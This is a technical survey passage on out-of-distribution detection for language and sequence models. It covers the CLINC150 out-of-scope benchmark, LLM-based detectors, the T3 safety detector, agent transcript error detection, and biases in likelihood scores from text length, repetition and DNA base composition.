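Users of a banking assistant know roughly what it is for, so it has little need to detect unrelated text such as film reviews. The difficult inputs are reasonable requests that it doesn't support. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) collected such requests for the dataset now called CLINC150. The dataset has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, and 1,200 "out-of-scope" requests that match none of them, such as a question about how the user's sports teams are doing.

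Paid workers wrote some of the out-of-scope requests by mistake, when a request meant for one of the 150 intents didn't fit any of them. They wrote the rest in response to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Each prompt supplied at most four requests, to keep them varied. Only about 69% of the requests written for these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

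The procedure also removes some source artifacts. The same kind of worker wrote both groups in the same style, and Larson and colleagues lowercased all the text and deleted final punctuation. They also kept all in-scope requests from one worker in the same data split, so a classifier couldn't benefit from recognising a worker's habits.

BERT, a pretrained network similar to RoBERTa, was the best classifier. It named the correct intent for 96.2% of in-scope requests but caught only 52.3% of out-of-scope ones when it used a confidence threshold. Rasa, a commercial-style toolkit, caught the most out-of-scope requests in the main comparison, 66.0%, after training on 250 out-of-scope examples. Uppaal and colleagues' untuned RoBERTa, however, separated CLINC150 from newsgroup posts perfectly. CLINC150 can therefore be trivial as an OOD set for another source but difficult when the task is to detect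 its own out-of-scope requests.

Text from other sources was also an unreliable substitute for real out-of-scope requests during training. Larson and colleagues trained a separate filter on the 250 out-of-scope requests plus 14,750 sentences from Wikipedia. BERT then caught 40.4% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 46.5% when they left out the Wikipedia sentences and balanced the data by using fewer in-scope examples. Three simpler classifiers improved with the Wikipedia sentences, but none caught more than 40%.

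Papers still use CLINC150, but not always with the same test setup, so their results may not be comparable. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) puts all 1,200 out-of-scope requests in the test set and treats only 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) re-splits the data 6:1:3. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps the original test set but notes that two earlier papers on text clustering discarded the out-of-scope requests.

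### Large language models as detectors

A large language model (LLM) can act as a detector without training on the ID texts. The prompt lists the supported intents, and the model either chooses one or answers "out of scope". *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) also includes the preceding conversation in the prompt.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) tests this approach on CLINC150 using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It compares Haiku with a fine-tuned RoBERTa and a simple word-based classifier, both trained with 250 out-of-scope examples. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's reported recall and F1.

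| System | Correct intent, in-scope requests | Out-of-scope requests caught | Rejections that were right | In-scope requests wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 90.7% | 36.4% | 89% | 1.0% |
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% | 98% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | 84% | 3.5% |

Claude caught far more out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it also rejected about 14 times as many valid ones. RoBERTa might catch many more if it were allowed to reject 3.5% of valid requests, as Claude did. Rodrigues and Vas compare each system at only one setting, so their results don't show which would be better at the same false-alarm rate. The requests have been public since 2019, so Claude may have seen some of them in training.

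Prompting an LLM changes what "out of distribution" means, because the prompt sets which requests are in scope. Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and gave Claude only the relevant app's list. It named the correct intent for about 94% of requests to either app. A RoBERTa trained on the first app's intents got none of the second app's right, because it had no outputs for them. Since a developer can bring a request into or out of scope by editing the list, the test measures whether a model can apply a list of intents, rather than whether it can notice that an input is unlike its training data.

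The median LLM response took 981 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa. *DROID* (2025) likewise describes LLMs as often too slow for live use and smaller, well-adapted models as still competitive.

Real users are harder to handle than paid workers. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) used requests to live chatbots for a mattress shop, a seller of fitness supplements and an online gaming company, plus 6,492 requests to their own company's system. They combined a small classifier with an LLM:

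1. The classifier names the most likely intents, and a second method measures how poorly the request's features match those of the training requests.
2. If the mismatch is small, the system accepts the classifier's answer.
3. Otherwise, Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small LLM, receives descriptions of the three most likely intents and either chooses one or answers "out of scope".

Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned the LLM without any out-of-scope requests. They took valid requests, offered the model three wrong intents, and trained it to reject all three. When they sent every request from their own system to the LLM, this training raised the share of out-of-scope requests the LLM caught from 40.3% to 69.8%. Only about half of its rejections were correct, both before and after the training.

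On the three public datasets, the best version of the combined system had an average F1 of 0.761, a modest gain over earlier published results of 0.745 for a prompted Claude 3 Haiku and 0.752 for a two-step method built on another small LLM. A system can also have the highest F1 and still handle many valid requests incorrectly. On the gaming company's test set, where about 68% of requests are out of scope, the two-step method had the highest F1, at 0.739. It caught 95.0% of the out-of-scope requests but handled only 41.1% of the valid ones correctly.

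LLMs can also help build harder tests. *Text Meets Topology* (2025), which studies collections of linked documents, uses an LLM to choose which classes to hide. In one setting, the LLM is instructed to pick classes that resemble the remaining ones, which avoids the easy contrast between different datasets. However, the paper also prompts an LLM to act as the detector, and the classes may be easier for an LLM to separate when a similar model was used to select them for their resemblance.

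## Benchmarks for models that generate text

Models that write summaries, translations or answers have no fixed list of classes, and a general-purpose model's training data may be vast and undisclosed. Researchers therefore have to choose what counts as in-distribution, and each choice tests something different.

| What counts as ID | What it can test | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning set | Whether a detector notices inputs outside the one job a model was tuned for | The model may handle those inputs well, and a general assistant's fine-tuning set covers almost every subject |
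| A declared use | Whether a request fits the purpose the developer chose | Unusual requests can be legitimate, and harmful ones can look ordinary |
| Text from before a cutoff date | Whether a detector notices new events, names and products | Most new text contains nothing new |
| The pretraining corpus | Whether the model has trained on anything like the input | The corpus is often secret and too large to compare with |

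### The fine-tuning set: a summariser for BBC news

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained summariser on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with short summaries, then gave it text from other sources. The near-OOD sets are news from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and from 38 publications in the Newsroom dataset. The far-OOD sets are Reddit stories, forum discussions and chats.

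The summariser has an encoder, which processes the article, and a decoder, which writes the summary. This allows two kinds of score:

1. Average the encoder's feature vectors over all tokens of the article to get an input vector $z$. Average the decoder's over the summary to get an output vector $w$.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the input vectors of 10,000 training articles, and another to the output vectors of their reference summaries.
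3. For a new article, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of $z$ or $w$ from the matching Gaussian.
4. Subtract the distance to a background Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of web pages called C4. For inputs, the relative score is

$$S_{\text{rel}}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_{\text{web}}(z).$$

A high relative score means that the article resembles general web text more than BBC news. For the output score, the background is the set of summaries the model wrote for the web pages. The input score is available before the model writes anything, while the output score can also reflect a bad summary.

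| Score | CNN/*Daily Mail* | Newsroom | Reddit | Forums | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

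Perplexity here is low when the model gives high probability to the words of its own summary, given the article. Its AUROC of 0.424 on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles is below chance, so summaries of those articles usually had lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles. A useless summary can also have low perplexity. For some CNN articles, the model's whole summary was "All images are copyrighted", which probably has low perplexity because it is a stock sentence whose words are easy to predict.

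Ren and colleagues also asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with perplexity, using Kendall's rank correlation. On BBC articles the correlation was 0.256. If no ratings are tied, this means that the summary with the lower perplexity had the higher rating in about 63% of pairs. On chats the correlation fell to 0.068, or about 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

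They therefore combined perplexity with the relative output score to decide when the system should withhold a summary. Adding the two ranks raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.300 to 0.415 across all the rated datasets, but on BBC articles alone the correlation fell slightly, from 0.256 to 0.250. The output score seems to help mostly by identifying datasets that the summariser handles badly, and much less by identifying bad summaries within a dataset.

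The translation half of the benchmark shows that text from an unfamiliar source does not always lead to bad output. An English–French model trained on data from a translation competition was tested on legal, medical and religious texts, computer manuals, film subtitles and Reddit comments. The relative input score reached 0.957 on passages from the Koran but only 0.389 on legal text. Legal text also had the largest share of words in common with the training data. The model translated it well, so flagging it would have had little benefit, as with the Yelp reviews that the SST-2 classifier handled well.

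The same doubt applies to CNN articles. Ren and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate the input vectors of BBC articles from those of web pages, and it reached an AUROC of 0.997 on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The classifier may have learned to recognise the BBC's house style, which is a source artifact unless the user only wants summaries of BBC articles. Later work, including *AP-OOD* (2026), still tests detectors on summarisation and translation.

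### A declared use: *Trust the Typical*

A developer can also describe what a model is for, or collect examples of acceptable requests, and treat everything else as OOD. Some deployed tools already compare prompts with examples. According to *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia's NeMo turns each prompt into a vector and retrieves the most similar request type the developer has stored. Retrieval alone doesn't detect unfamiliar prompts, because every prompt has a closest match. The paper compares six tools and marks only one, Guardrails AI, as covering OOD inputs.

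*Trust the Typical* applies the idea to safety. Its detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 acceptable prompts and flags whatever looks different. The prompts come from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three collections of instructions for chatbots. The paper's appendix adds a fourth source, HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of chatbot replies. T3 works as follows:

1. Three pretrained networks each turn a text into a vector.
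2. Around every reference vector, T3 draws a ball just large enough to contain its $k$ nearest neighbours in the reference set. It records whether the new text falls inside any of these balls, and how many.
3. Around the new text, T3 draws a ball that contains its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other test texts. It records whether any reference vectors fall inside, and how many.
4. This gives four numbers per network, or 12 in total. A model fitted only to acceptable prompts then scores how unusual the combination is. Ganguly and colleagues tried a mixture of Gaussians and a one-class support vector machine (SVM).

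The table shows results on two collections of offensive tweets, OffensEval and Davidson.

| Detector | OffensEval AUROC | OffensEval FPR95 | Davidson AUROC | Davidson FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3, one-class SVM | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.991 | 3.5% |
| Perspective API | 0.921 | 51.7% | 0.979 | 10.7% |
| PolyGuard | 0.783 | 53.2% | 0.879 | 22.2% |
| DuoGuard | 0.827 | 75.2% | 0.895 | 61.7% |

Ganguly and colleagues call DuoGuard the best baseline and compare T3's FPR95 with DuoGuard's. But Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, had a lower FPR95 than DuoGuard on both datasets. On Davidson, T3's advantage is eighteenfold over DuoGuard but only about threefold over Perspective API.

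The meaning of FPR95 is also in doubt. The paper defines it as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but its numbers fit a different measure, the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In one test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, FPR95 was 4.35%, which matches 2 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of safe ones. In another test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, it was 22.17%, which matches 133 of the harmful prompts but again no whole number of safe ones. So the 2.0% on OffensEval is probably the share of harmful texts that T3 missed. That would still be a strong result, but it wouldn't be the very low false-alarm rate that the paper reports.

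The two sets come from different sources, which could also explain the strong result. A detector that only separated tweets from chatbot instructions would do just as well on these tests, but it would also flag a tweet about the weather.

T3's design could make such a difference in source easier to exploit, because step 3 compares each text with the other test texts. Tweets from one dataset are likely to lie close together, which keeps the ball around each of them small and leaves few instructions inside it. In an ablation on four sets of tests, T3 had an FPR95 of 21% to 35% with only the numbers from step 2, and at most 4% with only those from step 3. Most of the performance therefore comes from the step 3 numbers, which depend on the rest of the test set. In a live service, a harmful prompt would usually arrive among ordinary ones, so its nearest neighbours would be different.

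Simple distances did much worse on the same data, which is some evidence against the rival explanation. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.803 on OffensEval and 0.772 on Davidson. Uppaal and colleagues had found that such distances often separate text sources almost perfectly, so these scores should have been higher if the source were obvious from the vectors. However, the scores don't include the comparison with other test texts.

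The paper's test of over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that look risky, is a better reply because its safe and harmful prompts both come from one benchmark, OR-Bench, which should reduce the difference in source. T3 still had an AUROC of 0.934 with the SVM and 0.911 with the Gaussian mixture, so it can detect more than a change of dataset. But its FPR95 rose to 25.2% and 22.2%, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, did better at 14.8%. Ganguly and colleagues had also retrained T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, so the test can't show how often the general version would reject such requests.

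The general version did poorly on XSTest, an attack dataset in which many prompts read like ordinary questions. Its AUROC was 0.580 with the SVM and 0.679 with the Gaussian mixture, compared with 0.842 for DuoGuard. These results are consistent with T3 relying heavily on differences in style.

The cross-domain results are weaker evidence, though they look more impressive. Without retraining, T3 had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on harmful prompts about computer code and about human resources. The safe prompts in these tests were still the general instructions, so a detector that flagged every question about human resources would also have scored well. In the tests in 14 languages, AUROC with the SVM was between 0.977 and 0.982 for every language, but the harmful prompts were again compared with the general safe prompts, not with harmless ones collected in the same way.

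Running T3 on the inoffensive tweets that OffensEval and Davidson also contain would check this directly. If T3 flagged those almost as often as the offensive tweets, the headline results would mostly measure the difference between tweets and instructions.

Results also depend on the choice of reference examples. When Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred replies in HH-RLHF as ID and the rejected replies as OOD, every detector they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. They explain that the preferred replies include lists of profanities and often differ only slightly from the rejected ones. Yet the appendix lists HH-RLHF as a source of T3's acceptable prompts, which the paper describes as free of toxic examples.

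### Text from before a cutoff date

A benchmark could treat text written before a model's training data cutoff as ID and text written later as OOD. The dates are easy to check, and the model can't have trained on the later text if its developer stopped collecting data at the cutoff.

A new text may contain nothing unfamiliar. An onion soup recipe posted last week is much like thousands of older ones. If one in ten of the later texts mentions something new, a detector that ranks those above all the older texts but can't distinguish the rest from older texts would have an AUROC of 0.1 + 0.9/2, or 0.55. To score much higher, it would need some other clue to the date, such as a year printed in the text.

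The opposite error is also possible, because an old text can be unfamiliar. Old letters from a private archive count as ID under this definition even if no one had digitised them when the model was trained. The definition suits narrower questions, such as whether a detector flags requests about products that didn't exist at the cutoff. The fairest test of that would compare recent texts about new products with equally recent texts about old ones.

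### The pretraining corpus

A general model has, in the most literal sense, learned from its pretraining corpus, but Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, explain why that corpus rarely works as a reference. Companies often keep it secret. Even a public corpus is usually too large for computing the averages and covariances that many detectors need, and a small sample can misrepresent such varied data.

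They work around this by estimating the average training feature from the model's weights. Their estimate is the point where the model's raw outputs for all tokens are as equal as possible, which is the origin for the small Llama model in their case study. On a set of commonsense questions, a score using this point had an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.628 when they estimated the average from the question set's training examples and 0.632 for perplexity.

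These figures measure how well the score detects wrong answers. A model can answer a familiar question wrongly and an unfamiliar one correctly, so they don't show whether the score can distinguish material that was in the corpus from material that wasn't.

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, also cite undisclosed pretraining data, and study how difficult an input is instead. They measure how much of a model's final feature vector $h$ is concentrated in its largest entries. With $\mathcal{T}$ the 10% of entries that are largest in absolute value, their main measure is

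$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

Harder mathematics problems, extra wrong options in multiple-choice questions and longer contexts all raised this concentration. The trend is clear in dataset averages but noisy for single inputs, which are what a detector has to classify.

In one experiment, they avoided the problem of undisclosed training data by training a small model from scratch on artificial facts and logical rules, so they knew exactly what it had learned from. For material the model had mastered, its features first became more concentrated and later spread out again, while its features for less familiar material stayed more concentrated. This allows a clean test of familiarity, though the model is far simpler than a commercial one.

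### Mathematical reasoning

*Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems (360 of them for fine-tuning), as the ID data in its main test. Because Llama 2's pretraining data are secret, Wang and colleagues count another dataset as OOD only if its problems exceed the base model's abilities. Five other collections of word problems are near-OOD, and five branches of harder mathematics, such as geometry and number theory, are far-OOD.

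Output scores have a weakness on math problems, because very different problems can have the same answer. For example, $1+3$ and $\int_1^3 x\,dx$ both equal 4. Wang and colleagues found only 14 distinct tokens among the 16,136 in one set of easy arithmetic answers, compared with 2,980 distinct tokens among 10,000 in translated text.

Their detector, TV Score, uses the route that features take through the network instead of the end point. For each layer $l$, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance $f_l$ between the output's average features and those of the ID problems, and then averages the changes from layer to layer:

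$$S_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lvert f_l - f_{l-1} \rvert.$$

On familiar problems, the features changed less in the last layers. On others, they kept changing.

| Score on Llama 2 7B | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.787 | 0.601 |
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.759 | 0.603 |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.749 | 0.445 |
| TV Score | 0.988 | 0.926 |

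TV Score's lead is large, but it isn't clear that the score measures mathematical unfamiliarity. One near-OOD set, SingleOp, consists of problems that need a single operation, which a model fine-tuned on multi-step arithmetic should be able to solve. TV Score still flagged about 96% of them, so it may respond to the wording of the problems in each dataset. The scores also correlated only weakly with whether the model's answers were correct, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.16. The ID and OOD problems come from different datasets, and the ID test set has only 240 problems.

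Wang and colleagues ran a more closely matched test with ordinary sentence vectors, using one branch of a single mathematics dataset as ID and the other branches as OOD. The AUROC of the input Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.38 to 0.89, depending on the pair.

More recent research looks for errors within a chain of reasoning. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) uses changes in a model's internal features to find the first wrong step. The paper names distribution shift as the main obstacle to using its detector in practice, because the gap between correct and incorrect steps may not persist under shift.

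### Agent transcripts and long conversations

An agent, a model that acts through tools, produces a transcript of its reasoning, actions and the results. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, built TrajBench, a set of 63,484 transcripts from 13 tasks in areas such as programming, web browsing and simulated physical environments. Half are successful. To make each of the others, the researchers inserted an error into a successful transcript and had a language model write the steps that followed. The errors include wrong reasoning, needless loops and carrying on after the task is complete or has become impossible.

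The detector must identify whether a transcript contains an error and at which step it first occurs. A predicted step counts only if the detector also describes the error roughly correctly, because models could often guess the step number without identifying the error.

| Detector | F1 | Error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained for the task | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained for the task | 70.4% | 5.5% |
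| Qwen3 8B, untrained for the task | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD (Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned) | 81.8% | 53.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem, but the largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, so their result is weak evidence about the far larger models available in 2026.

TrajBench labels an agent's behavior by whether it goes wrong, not by whether the situation is new to the agent. An agent that handles a new website correctly counts as normal, and one that needlessly repeats a familiar action counts as anomalous. Liu and colleagues tested the detector under distribution shift by leaving the simulated physical environments out of its training data. Its F1 on those environments was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% it reached when training included them, but the share of errors it located fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

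A language model wrote the ending of every faulty transcript, while the normal ones kept their original endings. The detector may therefore have transferred well because it learned that model's writing habits, which would be the same in every domain, rather than how to spot errors. Having the same model rewrite the endings of normal transcripts, without adding errors, would remove this clue.

Long conversations also raise the question of whether a detector should judge the latest message or the whole conversation. Every message to a travel assistant might be ordinary by itself, while the conversation drifts from booking a flight to disputing a tenancy. A detector that scores only the latest message could miss this drift, but one that scores the whole conversation might respond to its length instead. The risk from length is worth taking seriously because, in Jin and colleagues' experiments,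 lengthening the background text from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens was enough to change the model's final features.

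## Length, repetition and averaging in token sequences

A language model's log-likelihood for a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each token adds a negative term, so a long text can look unfamiliar just because it is long. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to each token of a 20-token text and 0.4 to each token of a 10-token text. The log-likelihoods are 20 × ln 0.5 = −13.9 and 10 × ln 0.4 = −9.2, so the shorter text scores higher even though its tokens are less predictable. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −0.92, or perplexities of 2 and 2.5, which correctly ranks the longer text as more predictable.

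In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues tested detectors with IMDB film reviews as ID and SST-2 sentences as OOD. Total log-likelihood had an AUROC near 0, meaning that nearly every OOD text was more likely than nearly every review, while perplexity reached 0.969. They suspect that length is the cause, because an IMDB example is a full paragraph and an SST-2 example is only one or two sentences. If the two datasets were swapped, total log-likelihood would probably appear to work well because of the same flaw, since a detector that only counted tokens would flag almost every review.

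Length may also explain a strange result in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). With newsgroup posts as ID, the raw likelihood from Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.008 on SST-2 but 0.755 on IMDB, whose reviews are about as long as the posts. The paper doesn't attribute this to length. Going by the paper's notation, the likelihood comes from the pretrained model before any tuning on newsgroup posts, so the score contained little information about which texts were ID.

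Per-token scores are better, but they don't remove every effect of length. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that in generated answers, the average token log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten further tokens after position 20. If ordinary text follows a similar trend, longer texts will still look somewhat more familiar. An average over ten tokens is also much noisier than one over a thousand, so short ID texts will cause a disproportionate share of false alarms.

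Averaging can also hide a local problem. A token with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9 to a text's total surprise. That raises the average by 0.69 in a ten-token text, but by only 0.007 in a thousand-token text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result for a wide class of language models: if a model is confident and correct on a long enough input, there is another input on which its prediction is wrong but has a log-perplexity close to zero.

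Very short texts have the opposite problem, because they give a detector little information. For question-answering systems, Zhang and colleagues therefore have the tuned model answer the question first and then score the question and answer together. In their example, a model tuned on mathematics problems is asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, and its answer is much stranger than the question. It calculates that 30 of 50 states is 60%, that 60% of 50 is 30, and that the answer is 30.

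A simple test for length effects is to use the token count as an OOD score. If it does nearly as well as the detector, the benchmark can't show that the detector uses anything other than length. Researchers can also group texts by length and report AUROC for each group. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) does this for the related task of recognising a model's training texts. The AUROC of Min-K%++, one of the methods it compares, fell by 5.1% between texts of 128 and 256 words, a drop that a single pooled AUROC would not show.

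### Repeated phrases

Repetition makes text easier to predict. Suppose a customer writes a ten-token complaint and a language model gives each token a probability of 1/20, for a perplexity of 20. The customer then accidentally pastes the complaint twice. If the model gives each token in the second copy a probability of 0.8, the perplexity of the whole message drops to 5, which makes the message look much more familiar even though the duplication made it odder.

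Models probably learn to repeat words from ordinary text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in a training corpus and found that a word was more likely to appear again the more often it had already appeared in a passage. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), sentences became more probable as they were repeated, especially those that were probable to begin with. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found similar behaviour in speech models, which said "purple" more often after researchers had inserted the word several times.

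Arora and colleagues ran into the problem when they used MNLI as ID and altered or specially constructed sentence pairs as OOD.

| OOD pairs | Perplexity AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" added once to the second sentence | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 0.445 | 0.605 |
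| One word misspelled in the first sentence | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| Second sentence copies the first but uses an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |
| Reasoning about numbers, with much overlap between sentences | 0.275 | 0.758 |

Perplexity does worse than chance in every row. It does worst on the antonym pairs, where the second sentence is almost a copy of the first and the AUROC is 0.045. The score is still informative there, since reversing it would give 0.955. A detector that flagged both unusually low and unusually high perplexity would catch many of these pairs, but it would also raise more false alarms on ordinary predictable text.

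The misspelling result is odd, because a misspelled word should make a sentence harder to predict. An AUROC below 0.5 suggests that the pairs chosen for editing were already more predictable than the pairs used for comparison. Comparing each edited pair with its own original would avoid this problem.

DNA models can also assign low perplexity to repetitive or low-complexity sequences. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) took the generated sequence with the lowest perplexity from each of 27 runs, and 26 of them failed a check for repeats or low complexity.

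Repeating a word more times can raise or lower its probability, depending on the number of copies and where the probability is measured. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) repeated a word up to 30 times and measured its probability at two places. Directly after the repeated block, the probability rose and levelled off in the three models tested. One clause later, it rose and then fell in all 13 models tested. In the largest of these, Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability fell from 0.223 after three copies to 0.065 after 30. Repetition should therefore lower perplexity mainly within the repeated stretch, while its effect on the text that follows is harder to predict.

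To test a detector for this weakness, researchers could add one, two, five and ten copies of a phrase to ID texts and track the score. They would also need versions with the same amount of varied text added, to separate the effect of repetition from that of length. Wang used controls of this kind, including random filler of the same length and 30 copies of an unrelated word. Whether the detector should flag the repetitive version depends on what it is used for. A complaint pasted twice is still a complaint, but a chatbot's operator would want to know if it kept repeating one sentence.

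### Base composition in bacterial DNA

A likelihood score can also depend mostly on statistics that have little to do with the classes. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest example, using a benchmark built from bacterial DNA. A classifier of known bacteria will often receive sequences from unknown ones, because an estimated 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unidentified bacteria.

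The benchmark divides its classes by date of discovery. Ten classes discovered before 2011 are ID, 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016 are OOD data for tuning, and 60 discovered later are OOD data for testing. A cutoff date works better here than for general text, because a newly discovered class is always new to the classifier. Every sequence is 250 letters long, so a detector can't use length to tell ID from OOD sequences.

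A recurrent network trained on the ID sequences had an AUROC of only 0.626 when its likelihood was used as the score. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C. GC-content varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, and related bacteria tend to have similar values.

A toy model shows how an unfamiliar sequence can get a higher likelihood than the training data. Suppose the training sequences are 60% G and C, and a model has learned only the letter frequencies: 0.3 each for G and C, and 0.2 each for A and T. A typical training sequence of 250 letters then has a log-likelihood of 150 × ln 0.3 + 100 × ln 0.2, or about −342. An unfamiliar sequence of the same length with 70% G and C has a higher log-likelihood, about −331, whatever order its letters are in.

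Ren and colleagues correct for this with a second model of the background. They assume that a sequence $x$ has a background part $x_B$ and a part $x_S$ with patterns specific to the ID classes, and that the two are independent. The score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_B)\,p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)\,p_{\theta_0}(x_S)} \approx \log \frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)},$$

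where $p_\theta$ is the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. A low value suggests OOD. To train the background model, they mutate the ID sequences by replacing each letter with a random different one with a probability of usually 10% to 20%. This damages specific patterns but leaves the overall composition much the same. If both models capture the background equally well, those terms cancel.

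The cancellation leaves a little of the bias because random mutations make the letter frequencies more equal. In the toy example, a 10% mutation rate changes the frequency of G from 0.3 to about 0.293 and that of A from 0.2 to about 0.207. The unfamiliar sequence's advantage shrinks from about 10 to 1.4.

| Score on bacterial DNA | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.525 |
| Likelihood | 0.626 |
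| MSP | 0.634 |
| Average confidence of 20 classifiers | 0.695 |
| Likelihood ratio, mutations only | 0.732 |
| Likelihood ratio, mutations and a penalty on large weights | 0.755 |

The ratio is the best score in the comparison, but it still ranks about a quarter of the pairs incorrectly. The same method did much better on images, raising AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against handwritten digits. The likelihood of those images mostly tracked the number of black pixels, and the two kinds of image are very different once that effect is removed. The new bacteria, however, are scattered among the known ones on the same family tree. Detection was better for classes genetically further from the known ones, with a correlation of 0.57.

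For text, Zhang and colleagues use a pretrained language model as the background model and its fine-tuned version as the ID model. With newsgroup posts as ID and SST-2, RTE and IMDB as OOD, the likelihood ratio from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 1.000 on each dataset. An earlier study with smaller models had found that this ratio performed worse than contrastive training, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in results to scale. But these dataset pairs are easy, since nearest-neighbour distance on an untuned RoBERTa also separates them almost perfectly.

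The ratio doesn't fully remove the effect of length either, because it is still a sum over tokens. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each token in a newsgroup post by 0.1, a 300-token post has a log-ratio of 30 in favour of ID, while an equally typical ten-token post has a log-ratio of 1. This difference could help the detector flag SST-2's short sentences, but it can't explain the result on IMDB.

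Researchers can test whether a detector relies on background statistics by matching those statistics between ID and OOD sequences. For DNA, they can compare sequences with the same GC-content, and for text, they could match the share of common words. If the detector's AUROC falls sharply after matching, much of its original performance came from the background.

### Averaging token features

Detectors that use features instead of likelihoods usually have to reduce many token vectors to one, and most average them. *AP-OOD* gives a simple example of how averaging can hide the difference between ID and OOD sequences. Each sequence has two tokens with two features each. ID sequences have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD sequences have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can separate them.

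The proposed remedy is attention pooling, which replaces the plain average with a weighted one. If $z_1, \dots, z_S$ are the token vectors and $w$ is a learned vector called a query, the pooled vector is

$$\bar z = \sum_{s=1}^{S} a_s z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top z_s)}{\sum_{r=1}^{S} \exp(\beta\, w^\top z_r)}.$$

Tokens that point in the direction of $w$ get more weight, and $\beta$ controls how much more. With $\beta = 0$, the formula gives the plain average.

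With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the products $w^\top z_s$ for an ID sequence are 2 and −2, so the weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96). For an OOD sequence, both products are 0, so the weights are equal and the pooled vector is (0, 0), which is now easy to separate from the ID vector.

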